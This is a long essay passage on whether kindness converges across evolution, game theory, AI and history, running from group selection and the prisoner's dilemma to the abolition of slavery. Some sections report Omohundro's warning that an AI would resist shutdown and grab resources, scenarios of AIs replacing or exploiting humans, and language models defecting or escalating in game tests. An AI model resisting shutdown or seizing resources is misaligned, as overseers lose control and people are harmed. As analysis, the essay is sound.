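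In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) reported that annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, compared with 9.1 percent among unselected hens living alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mainly because the hens lived longer. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, while daily laying rose from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hens. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Muir suggested that group selection might have made beak-trimming unnecessary, which would mean that the hens had largely stopped injuring one another.

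The biologist David Sloan Wilson, who interviewed Muir for Prosocial World, describes a parallel experiment in which breeding from the best layer in each cage of nine produced a strain of violent hens. Wilson says the best layer was usually the worst bully, and that only three hens survived in one cage. Muir did not dispute this, but his 1996 paper compared the selected hens with unselected ones. Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behaviour of hens in cages of 12, and the third stock in that study was a commercial strain. The published trial is therefore good evidence that selecting whole cages made hens safer for one another, but weaker evidence about the effects of selecting the best layer in each cage.

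Muir's beetles and hens evolved in opposite directions because he selected for different results. When food was scarce, a beetle could feed itself by eating a slower neighbour. Muir judged the hens by how many eggs each cage produced, so families that killed one another lost out because they had fewer hens left to lay. Wade's experiment shows that even selection among groups need not favour restraint. Selection spreads whatever behaviour produces the result that determines who reproduces, whether that behaviour is peaceful or cannibalistic. Anyone who claims that group selection leads to kindness therefore has to specify what makes a group succeed and explain why killing would not achieve it more easily.

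The peace that Muir produced also depended on which animals lived together. Newsham Hybrids, a pig-breeding company, used group selection and saw rapid improvements in welfare, but its new owners got rid of the selected lines. According to Muir, they called the animals "a bunch of pacifists" because the animals could not stand up to pigs that had not been selected the same way.

### From the laboratory to nature

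In every laboratory experiment in Goodnight's review, group selection produced a significant response, usually larger than the classical models suggest. One reason is that many of those models mix the survivors of all the successful groups before forming new ones. Wade instead founded each new population from a single old one, so differences between populations could build up over generations.

Another reason is that group selection can act on the way individuals affect each other. In 1990 Goodnight selected communities of two flour beetle species for population size and for how readily the beetles emigrated. When he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. A hen's output in Muir's cages likewise depended on her neighbours' behaviour as well as her own.

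These results show that group selection can work, but not that it has often worked without an experimenter. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that make it effective: few migrants, small groups, close relatedness, and the extinction of entire groups, with no survivors joining the surviving groups. It also notes that most biologists think these conditions are too rare for group selection to explain cooperation. Muir met them by choosing which birds lived together and which families bred. He says that selecting among groups formed at random does not work very well.

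### Altruism and war

War among early humans could have replaced whole groups, as Muir did with cages of hens. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates this possibility. Each person in the model is either altruistic or not, and either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Altruists lose 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 that their whole group shares. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant people in other groups. Only parochial altruists fight, because selfish people will not risk death for their group and tolerant people are not hostile to other groups.

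The main simulations had 20 groups, each with 26 members per generation, and a quarter of the people migrated every generation.

1. Every group meets another. The chance of a hostile meeting is 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares, so if half of each group is tolerant, three meetings in four are hostile.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. Evenly matched groups rarely fight.
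3. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. A losing group also loses a fraction of its survivors equal to 2.5 times the difference in fighters. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other are fighters, the losers lose half of those who remain.
4. The winners' offspring fill the empty places, and then everyone reproduces according to the benefits they received and the costs they paid.

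In the simulation, parochialism and altruism each died out without the other, but together they could spread. The population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state, only 4 percent of people were parochial altruists and 24 percent of meetings were hostile, but most people were tolerant and selfish. Random events occasionally tipped the population from one state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

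Tolerant altruists, the type in the model closest to benevolent people, were rare in both states. In one state, people were peaceful towards other groups but selfish within their own, while in the other they were generous within their group but hostile to outsiders. Choi and Bowles link this pattern to an experiment in Papua New Guinea, in which people favoured their own language group when giving and punished outsiders more severely than insiders for treating members of their group ungenerously.

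In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) argues that group selection makes less sense as an explanation of human social life the more carefully one thinks about it, and that it fits the facts poorly. A critic could also argue that Choi and Bowles's model overstates the danger of fighting. Raiders who ambush a few victims at a time run little risk and may gain land or mates, so they could have selfish reasons to fight. Choi and Bowles allow for such personal gains, but in their simulations the risk of death far outweighs them. If real raiding was much safer, war could have been common without selecting for altruism.

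The outcome also depends on group size and migration. Increasing either reduced both war deaths and the share of parochial altruists, because it made the groups more alike. The level of violence the model needs seems less of a problem. In the warlike state, 3.6 percent of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of the estimate that Choi and Bowles cite from archaeological and ethnographic evidence, although such estimates are uncertain.

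Choi and Bowles acknowledge having no evidence that the genes in their model exist. They claim only that a genetic predisposition to war, if humans have one, could have evolved together with altruism in this way. The model also leaves out learning, and they note ample evidence that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders.

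## When cooperation pays in repeated games

Natural selection needs many generations to make animals helpful, but an intelligent agent could work out that helping others is in its interest. Suppose it wants something that takes years to get, such as a cathedral or a trillion paperclips. Other agents can supply materials and knowledge or obstruct the project, and they are more likely to help an agent that has treated them well. The agent therefore does better by treating them well, whatever its final goal. On this instrumental argument, kindness is a convergent means, a step that nearly every long-term plan includes. The argument doesn't require sympathy or dependent young, so it could cover aliens and machines as well as primates.

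Mark Waser, who writes about machine ethics, treats cooperation as a universal subgoal. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), he argued that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, a pattern that goal-driven systems tend to settle into from many starting points. His *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2008) adds that humans are basically moral and lapse only because their foresight and intelligence are limited, which implies that a cleverer agent would lapse less. The LessWrong forum post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* says an agent will be ethical "in order to obtain assistance, prevent interference, and most effectively achieve my goals", and that a rational community should punish anyone who is not ethical, if only by withholding help. Much of the argument depends on that punishment, because it gives a selfish agent its reason to behave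 ethically.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro started from a similar premise, that nearly any goal calls for certain means, but reached the opposite conclusion. Omohundro (2008) warned that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser presents his own 2008 argument as a response to Omohundro. But he also treats whether to give a machine moral emotions it cannot modify as a critical design decision, and a designer who fully trusted the incentives would have little need for such emotions.

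Waser and Omohundro could agree that a rational agent cooperates when cooperating benefits it. They disagree about how often it does, which game theory can quantify.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the first player's payoffs in the usual version.

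| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| First player defects | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

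Repetition lets players respond to each other's earlier choices. In theory, this does not sustain cooperation if both players know which round is last, because nobody can punish a defection in that round. Each player then expects the other to defect at the end, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The instrumental argument therefore depends on the interaction having no known end.

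Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament. He received 14 entries, added a program that chose at random, and had every program play 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that unbroken cooperation would have earned. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that never defect first, and they averaged between 472 and 504 points. The best of the others averaged 401.

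Axelrod published the results and invited people to submit new programs to try to beat tit-for-tat. He received 62 programs from six countries, and players could not tell which round would be the last. Tit-for-tat won again. Fourteen of the top 15 programs were nice, and only one of the bottom 15 was. Axelrod then simulated evolution by letting each program multiply in proportion to its score. The one program in the top 15 that was not nice did well at first by exploiting weak programs, but it dwindled once those had died out.

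This supports the instrumental argument, because tit-for-tat cooperates without concern for anyone. But its success depends on the other entrants and on the scoring. A more lenient program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because other programs exploited its leniency. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) objected in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that a tournament with different rules can produce a different winner. Tit-for-tat won on total points, but it never outscores its opponent in a match, so it would have had no wins if Axelrod had counted matches won.

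If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they can keep taking turns retaliating until another accident ends the cycle. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that in simulations with errors, selection favoured a more generous version of tit-for-tat that cooperates after about a third of defections.

### How long the future has to be

Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. An agent that always cooperates with this player can expect

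R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

An agent that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + wP/(1 − w).

Cooperating pays at least as well when R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, which rearranges to

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A relationship with that chance of continuing lasts two rounds on average.

Tit-for-tat punishes less severely, so an agent can exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating, accepting one round of punishment each time. This earns T and S in turn, for an expected total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Always cooperating earns at least as much only when w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here. Tit-for-tat therefore needs a longer interaction, three rounds on average, to keep a selfish partner cooperating.

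Impatience lowers w just as an uncertain future does. If an agent values the next round only 90 percent as much as the present one, w falls by a tenth. An ageless machine with plans for the next thousand years could have a w very close to 1, so it would pass either test easily. The defenders of the argument are right that patience favours cooperation and that advanced minds may be very patient.

### When one side is stronger

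The formula also contains P, the payoff when both sides defect. If each defection is a hostile act, P is what a party gets from open conflict. An army or a monopoly on weapons raises P for the party that has it. In the next table, only the stronger party's P increases, while its other payoffs stay at 5 and 3. The other party still retaliates permanently after a defection.

| Stronger party's payoff from conflict | Chance of another round needed | Average length of such a relationship |
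|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 rounds |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 rounds |
| 3 | No future is long enough | – |

At 3, the stronger party does as well from conflict as from peace, so the threat of conflict gives it no reason to hold back. Above 3, it prefers conflict even with no prospect of a surprise attack. A poultry farmer deals with hens every day for decades, but this repetition gives him no reason to be kind to them, because they cannot retaliate.

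The formula has no term for intelligence. A more intelligent agent will judge more accurately both when cooperation pays and when it doesn't. Waser attributes cruelty to poor foresight, and sometimes he is right, as when a swindler underestimates how quickly word will spread. But someone who robs a victim with no friends, no memory of the event or no way to retaliate may have foreseen the consequences correctly.

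According to Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), Joshua Fox, who wrote *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010) with Carl Shulman, observed that instrumental benevolence comes from other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward. In a formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, rational agents likewise trade and cooperate only while this gains them more than taking the resources by force, according to the excerpt in the Future of Life Institute's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

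When power is very unequal, the weaker party can sometimes avoid war by offering tribute. Suppose the stronger party gets 3 from conflict, and the weaker one offers it 4 from cooperation instead of 3. The threshold drops back to (5 − 4)/(5 − 3), or 0.5. If the two still share 6 points, the weaker party keeps 2, which is better than the 1 it would get from fighting.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc for paperclips and can either buy it from humans or steal it from them. It buys the zinc if humans can punish theft, with fines or cuts to its electricity, and would rather do so than put up with the theft. Thompson then weakens the human position in stages.

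1. Humans can't punish the AI but can move to the territory of a rival AI. It limits its theft because people who flee produce nothing for it.
2. Humans have nowhere to go. A patient AI still takes only part of what they make, as a sensible autocrat does, because ruined subjects yield less later.
3. The AI has no lasting stake in human output. Humans can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and since nobody can steal goods that don't yet exist, the AI does better to pay for them in advance.

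Humans fare worse at each stage, but Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that faces no punishment or rivals and is also short-sighted.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that superior power leads automatically to slaughter. Its weak point is the assumption that humans will keep producing something the AI can't get more efficiently without them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, that once technology is advanced enough, biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. If machines could make more from the land and energy that people use, a patient AI that cares about future output would have a reason to replace them. Even where Thompson's model works, the AI spares people out of self-interest rather than benevolence.

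### Becoming trustworthy on purpose

A defender of the claim that kindness is inevitable can try to argue that cooperation leads to benevolence. Others may hesitate to deal with an agent that will betray them as soon as it benefits from doing so. If they can inspect its goals, even a purely selfish agent may gain by changing them so that it values keeping its word for its own sake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) proposes that an advanced AI might have this kind of instrumental reason to change its values, because doing so could help it cooperate and bargain better.

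The change would have to be visible to others and hard to reverse, though, or partners would have no more reason to trust the agent than before. The agent would also need to change only as much as its partners required. An AI that bargains with other AIs could gain by valuing honest dealings with them, but it would gain nothing by valuing the welfare of creatures that have no part in the bargaining, unless its partners cared about those creatures or took cruelty to them as a sign of bad character. People often judge one another by how they treat animals, so such pressure exists, but it depends on somebody powerful already caring about the weak.

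### What else repetition can stabilise

Even between equals, a long future can sustain many outcomes besides fair cooperation. The folk theorem shows that when sufficiently patient players repeat a game endlessly, an agreement to retaliate can sustain nearly any pattern of play that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 1.

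Suppose, for example, that one player defects in every second round while the other always cooperates, and each threatens to defect forever if the other departs from this pattern. The first player averages 4 points a round and the second 1.5. Permanent defection would give the second player only 1 point a round, so it accepts the pattern if the chance of another round is at least about 0.84. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection are also stable at that probability. The theory shows which outcomes can last but not which one the players will reach. That may depend on history, as someone arguing for contingency would expect.

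Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson extended the point to larger groups in their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. In their model, people can punish anyone who fails to do a required act, and also anyone who fails to punish. Once enough people follow this rule, each of them does better by complying than by being punished. The required act may contribute to the common good, but it could equally burden the person without helping the group. A community could use such punishment to enforce sharing food or returning runaway slaves.

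Competition between groups might remove the more wasteful rules, since a group that shares food may outlast one that burns it. But it would not remove a rule that strengthens the group at an outsider's expense. The moral rules that human societies share fit this pattern. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used ethnographic records from 60 societies to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It covered seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping the group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting prior possession. Wherever the records contained a moral judgement of one of these behaviours, it was favourable. This is impressive evidence of convergence among humans, but the list includes deference to superiors and omits helping a stranger who can never repay.

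### Extortion and generosity

For three decades after Axelrod's tournaments, many people thought the repeated prisoner's dilemma showed that decency wins. In 2012 a paper by the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson complicated that view. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* shows that a player who remembers only the previous round can fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does.

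One such extortioner uses these rules:

- After both players cooperated, it cooperates with probability 11/13.
- After it cooperated and the other defected, it cooperates with probability 1/2.
- After it defected and the other cooperated, it cooperates with probability 7/26.
- After both defected, it defects.

In the long run, the extortioner's average gain above 1 is always three times the other player's. The other player can raise its own score only by cooperating more, so its best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73 points per round, while the other player averages 1.91. The other player would average 3 if both always cooperated, but only 1 if it retaliated by always defecting.

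An extortioner therefore does best against a selfish opponent that adapts sensibly to its incentives. An opponent willing to lose points out of spite or a sense of fairness can hold both scores down until the extortioner changes its behaviour, provided the extortioner can learn. Anger at unfair treatment may therefore protect a fair arrangement better than cool calculation does.

Extortion works less well in an evolving population, because extortioners also meet each other and then score 1 each. In *From extortion to generosity* (2013), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin identified strategies that, like extortion, fix the relation between the two players' scores, but in the opponent's favour. When cooperation breaks down and both players score below 3, the generous player accepts the larger loss. In all but the smallest populations, generous strategies resisted invaders and could replace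 uncooperative strategies of the same class. When they allowed all strategies to evolve, selection disproportionately favoured generous ones. This result is among the strongest theoretical support for the view that evolution leads to something like kindness, and it doesn't depend on shared biology.

A year later, in *Collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, the same two researchers let the payoffs evolve along with the strategies. Players could now give up more of their own payoff to provide a larger benefit to their partners. As cooperators evolved to give more, defecting on them became more tempting, and cooperation often collapsed. A population's average payoff could fall even as the possible reward for mutual cooperation rose. So the success of generosity in the 2013 model depended on fixed payoffs, which are rare in nature and in economies.

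### Games between AI agents

Researchers can now run such games with language models, which reason about the situation in words. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, varying the chance that each round would be the last. The models were competitive but played differently. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to resume cooperating after a betrayal. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, and other players eliminated them. In that setting w is only 0.25, half the minimum needed for permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation.

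In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that if the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes. Since one sentence of context could change the result, it may be a mistake to infer that any of these models has a settled character.

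*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports that models that reason at greater length cooperate less, the opposite of what we would expect if cruelty came from too little thought, as Waser believes. In one game, each player could keep some points or put them into a shared pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, contributed only 20 percent of the time. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), players could also join an institution that could reward and punish. The o1 models again struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary models sustained cooperation.

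These results are weak evidence against the claim in *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* that cooperation is a convergent attractor and defection "the pathological exception". A model that reasons at length is not necessarily wise, and newer models may behave differently. All these systems also learned from human writing, including a good deal of game theory, so their kindness or greed is not independent evidence of how minds in general behave.

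Known endings also affect how language models play. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in open-ended crises but escalated sharply when there was a deadline, much as game theory predicts when players know which round is the last.

### Whether competition preserves good values

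Axelrod's programs played a fixed number of games under fixed rules, but competition among AI systems could continue for as long as there are resources to compete for. Some fear that such competition would eliminate every value that takes resources to act on, because agents that spend resources on leisure or mercy would be outcompeted by agents that don't. The AI researcher Beren Millidge challenged this fear in a keynote in San Diego in December 2025. He points out that human values also arose from harsh competition for limited resources. Individuals who band together can defeat individuals who fight alone, so competition produces cooperation. Groups then need ways to stop members from cheating, and he thinks many values began as such safeguards. Anger leads people to punish cheats, envy leads them to keep anyone from becoming too powerful, and they use ideas like duty and honour to teach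 the rules to the young. He thinks a society of many AIs might invent something similar.

Millidge is careful to say when this would happen. The agents need roughly equal power, interactions from which both sides can gain, memories of one another's conduct, and fairly good communication. He accepts that large gaps in power would weaken cooperation, but he notes a big difference between being stronger than anybody else and being stronger than everybody else combined. Until an AI reaches the second position, the rest can form a coalition against it. (He also says that forgiving tit-for-tat opens by not cooperating, when the standard version opens by cooperating, but little in his argument turns on this.)

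Another of Millidge's conditions is that agents cannot calculate too well. In his view, a rule such as "do not steal" summarizes a long calculation about what happens to thieves, and an AI that could work out exactly when theft would go unpunished would not need the rule. Waser thinks people do wrong because they can't see far enough ahead, but Millidge thinks people have values partly because of this same limitation, so great intelligence threatens those values.

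A commenter on the talk objected that useful habits are not values. A child learns to ask its parents for lifts and drops the habit when it no longer needs them. An AI that is friendly out of habit could drop its friendliness just as easily once it stopped being useful. Other commenters doubted that the machines' coalitions would include humans, given how humans have treated other animals. Millidge largely agreed. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not always do so, and that cooperation may be a large attractor without involving humans. The claim is plausible in this conditional form.

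Carlsmith is less hopeful than Millidge, and he distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off. For example, two countries that fear each other build huge arsenals, though both would rather have small ones and spend the money on other things. The remedy is coordination, and because all the parties want to end the competition, he is fairly optimistic that better technology for making and checking promises will help them.

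In the second case, good values are themselves a handicap. They would not be under what the AI researcher Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption, that a kind agent can copy whatever a ruthless agent does to gain resources. The kind agent can save, expand and defend itself in the same way, and differ only in what it finally does with its wealth.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail. His main example is an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible, which he calls a locust. It might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1 percent faster to the next. An agent that wants to use the galaxy for something, even for paperclips, won't do that. No one can bargain with the locust to stop the waste, because it wants the waste. Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps. A good agent may refuse to lie, have fragile humans to protect, or stop to check that its successors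 will share its values while a careless rival keeps multiplying.

A small handicap matters if growth compounds. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and one grows 1 percent more than the other at every step. After 70 steps it has about twice as much, and after 500 steps it has 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145 times as much. The slower agent then holds less than 1 percent of the total, even though it never lost a battle.

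The same arithmetic also supports the optimists if mutual trust saves kind agents enough on guards and lawyers to give them the 1 percent advantage. The result depends heavily on the size of that advantage. At 0.1 percent a step, the lead after 500 steps is only 1.65 to 1. If the free resources run out and growth stops after 70 steps, and defending territory is easier than seizing it, a 1 percent advantage may leave the lead at two to one. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80 percent chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, but offered little argument for it, and Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about wars between galaxies.

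Millidge gives a different reply in a talk, observing that no super-plankton has replaced all the others in nature, because returns diminish and an organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the rest. Rivals also benefit more from specialising against a species once it becomes very common. This is good reason to expect variety, but many surviving organisms are parasites, so variety alone does not protect kindness. A coalition could stop a locust only if it acted while the locust was still weak.

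Carlsmith similarly concludes that a good future probably requires limits on some kinds of competition, but enforcing those limits worries him nearly as much as the competition itself. Whoever enforced them would need great foresight and control, and could become a tyrant or halt growth and learning. He concedes that searching through all possible rivals is bound to turn up one that beats good agents, and that the rivals that actually arise may have handicaps of their own. He also grants that a locust civilization would have to be very intelligent to build its ships, and might still contain consciousness or even some beauty.

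Millidge argues that liberal values spread because they let large numbers of people work together, so liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Carlsmith warns against relying on this kind of evidence, because a century or so shows very few of the ways a society could organise itself to win.

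## Whether the abolition of slavery was bound to happen

Slavery existed in most large societies for thousands of years, and today no country openly defends it. Its abolition is the best historical example for people who think that societies grow kinder through some general process. They often quote Martin Luther King's remark that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. King was shortening a passage by Theodore Parker, an American Unitarian minister and abolitionist, from a sermon that appeared in 1853, when more than three million people were enslaved in the United States. Parker acknowledged that his hope was a matter of faith. As Patheos' *The Transient and the Permanent in Christianity* quotes him, he could see only a little way along the arc ("I cannot calculate the curve and complete the figure by experience of sight") and relied on his conscience for its direction.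 Professor Buzzkill's *Martin Luther King* notes that he also warned in the sermon that all America would soon tremble over slavery.

The philosopher Joshua Cohen looked for a mechanism that could justify the hope. Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, argued that the injustice of slavery helped to end it:

1. Enslaved people, like everyone else, have basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
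2. Slavery conflicts with all of these interests, and this conflict is what makes it unjust.
3. The same conflict produces opposition. Slaves work slowly, run away and revolt, and some onlookers come to see that slavery is wrong.
4. Opposition makes slavery expensive to maintain and weakens it against rival ways of organising work.
5. The facts that made slavery unjust therefore also made it less likely to survive, so its injustice is part of the reason it ended.

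Historians can check the third and fourth steps, so this is a much better argument than the proverb. But it shows only that slavery was under pressure. Slaves in ancient Rome wanted well-being and dignity as much as slaves in Jamaica did, and Spartacus led tens of thousands of them in revolt, yet Roman slavery lasted for centuries afterwards. Because this pressure had existed all along, it cannot by itself explain why slavery ended in the nineteenth century. Slaveholders could also resist it by paying for more guards, as long as slavery was profitable enough.

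The philosopher Michael Blake (2012), in a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, doubts that the pressure is strong enough to support predictions. He argues that people are good at persuading themselves that an unjust institution is just, and that their eventual failure to do so with slavery doesn't mean they will fail elsewhere. *Just No Damned Good* raises a different objection, that a moral property such as injustice always rests on other facts, which explain events equally well without it. A historian who knows that slaves were hungry and beaten can explain why they ran away without adding that slavery was unjust. This counts against using Cohen's argument to support moral realism, but not against his account of the pressure on slavery.

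### Whether slavery was dying anyway

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery had helped to finance British industry, that the sugar islands declined after the American Revolution, and that Britain then abolished slavery because its industrial economy no longer needed it. If he was right, abolition might still have been inevitable, because other industrialising countries would have had the same reason to abandon slavery, but benevolence would have played little part in it.

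Seymour Drescher attacked the idea of decline in *Econocide* (1977), whose title refers to Britain killing off a thriving part of its own economy. Trade figures support his case. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, that British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and that both shares were rising. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Over the next 35 years, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled, so planters there evidently still found slavery worthwhile.

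Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman reached a similar conclusion about the United States in *Time on the Cross* (1974). They calculated that slaves were a profitable investment and that southern slave farms were about 35 percent more efficient than northern family farms. They found no sign that economic forces alone would soon have ended slavery. Critics disputed the efficiency figure, partly because it relied on data from 1860, an exceptionally good year for cotton, and objected to the book's mild picture of how owners treated slaves. The finding that slavery was profitable has held up much better.

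Britain also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from trading in slaves. Kaufmann and Pape call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history and estimate its annual cost from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Percentage of British national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
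| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 |

These items add up to 1.95 percent, although Kaufmann and Pape give a total of 1.78. About three-quarters of the cost is business Britain might have done if it had stayed in the slave trade. That part of the estimate assumes that the trade and the sugar islands would have kept thriving, which Williams denied. The two items of direct spending come to 0.14 percent, less than the 0.23 percent that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

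Even so, the smaller figure is hard to explain by simple self-interest. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease. In 1833 Parliament voted slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending, for freeing more than 800,000 people. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on the naval patrols, which at their peak used over 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet. Critics in Parliament tried to withdraw the ships, and Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main influence on how members voted.

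Mechanisation would probably have reduced the number of slaves, but it gives little reason to expect that anyone would have banned slavery outright. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill responds to a longer-term version of the economic account, in which machines would eventually have made slaves unprofitable. Farmers in the American South did not widely harvest cotton by machine until after the Second World War, and much farm work and mining still depends on manual labour. Slaves also worked as domestic servants and were exploited for sex, and in ancient Greece some worked in banking and the civil service.

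### How the campaign began

If moral conviction was the main cause of abolition, we still need to explain why it took effect when it did. By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery wrong, according to Kaufmann and Pape, but almost nobody campaigned against it before the early 1780s. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown wrote *Moral Capital* (2006) about this gap between opinion and action. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, he compares it with the way people now think about meat. Many believe that killing animals for food is cruel but eat them anyway because, as they see it, that is how the world works.

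The first people to close the gap were the Quakers, a small Christian sect that distrusted wealth and rejected violence. Many Quakers had owned slaves. But the sect had no fixed doctrine enforced by a hierarchy, so members who thought slaveholding was against Quaker principles could persuade the others. Brown says that they at first wanted to purify their own community, and that they took up the cause in public only because of the politics surrounding the American Revolution.

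He does not claim that the revolution caused the antislavery movement. Before the revolution, slavery enriched nearly everyone with power in the British Empire, and they had little reason to bring it up. In the 1770s American patriots began to blame British slave merchants for slavery, and the British began to blame American plantation owners. After the war Britain no longer had to worry about how slaveholders in the southern states would react, and Parliament faced a smaller planter lobby. Many Britons also saw the loss of the colonies as a punishment from God.

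In 1787 a committee in London began a national campaign against the slave trade. By 1792 Parliament had received 519 petitions in a single wave, with about 390,000 signatures, slightly fewer than one for every five adult men. The House of Commons passed bills against the trade in 1792 and 1793, but neither passed the House of Lords. Then war with revolutionary France made reform look dangerous, and the campaign made little progress until 1806.

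Kaufmann and Pape attribute much of the British antislavery movement's later success to luck in finding allies. Only about thirty members of the Commons were committed abolitionists. In 1807 the aristocrats who ran the country needed to look responsive to the public, and banning an overseas trade threatened them less than giving more people the vote. After electoral reform in 1832, Protestants outside the Church of England made up about 21 percent of voters and often held the balance between the two main parties. Kaufmann and Pape believe that without these circumstances the British state would almost certainly not have paid for the antislavery programme.

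### Why it matters that Britain was so powerful

Dozens of countries abolished slavery in the century and a half after 1807, but many of these abolitions were connected, so they provide far fewer independent cases of convergence than their number suggests. Brown argues that Britain's defeat of Napoleon in 1815 turned a domestic movement into an international force, because Portugal, France and the Netherlands then faced British diplomatic or military pressure to give up their slave trades. Brazil had become the largest market for slaves by mid-century. In 1845 Britain authorised its navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 Brazil enforced a ban on imports. Gwee and Tan conclude that British naval patrols reduced the trade only modestly and that Brazil's law had a much larger effect, but Britain had helped to bring about that law.

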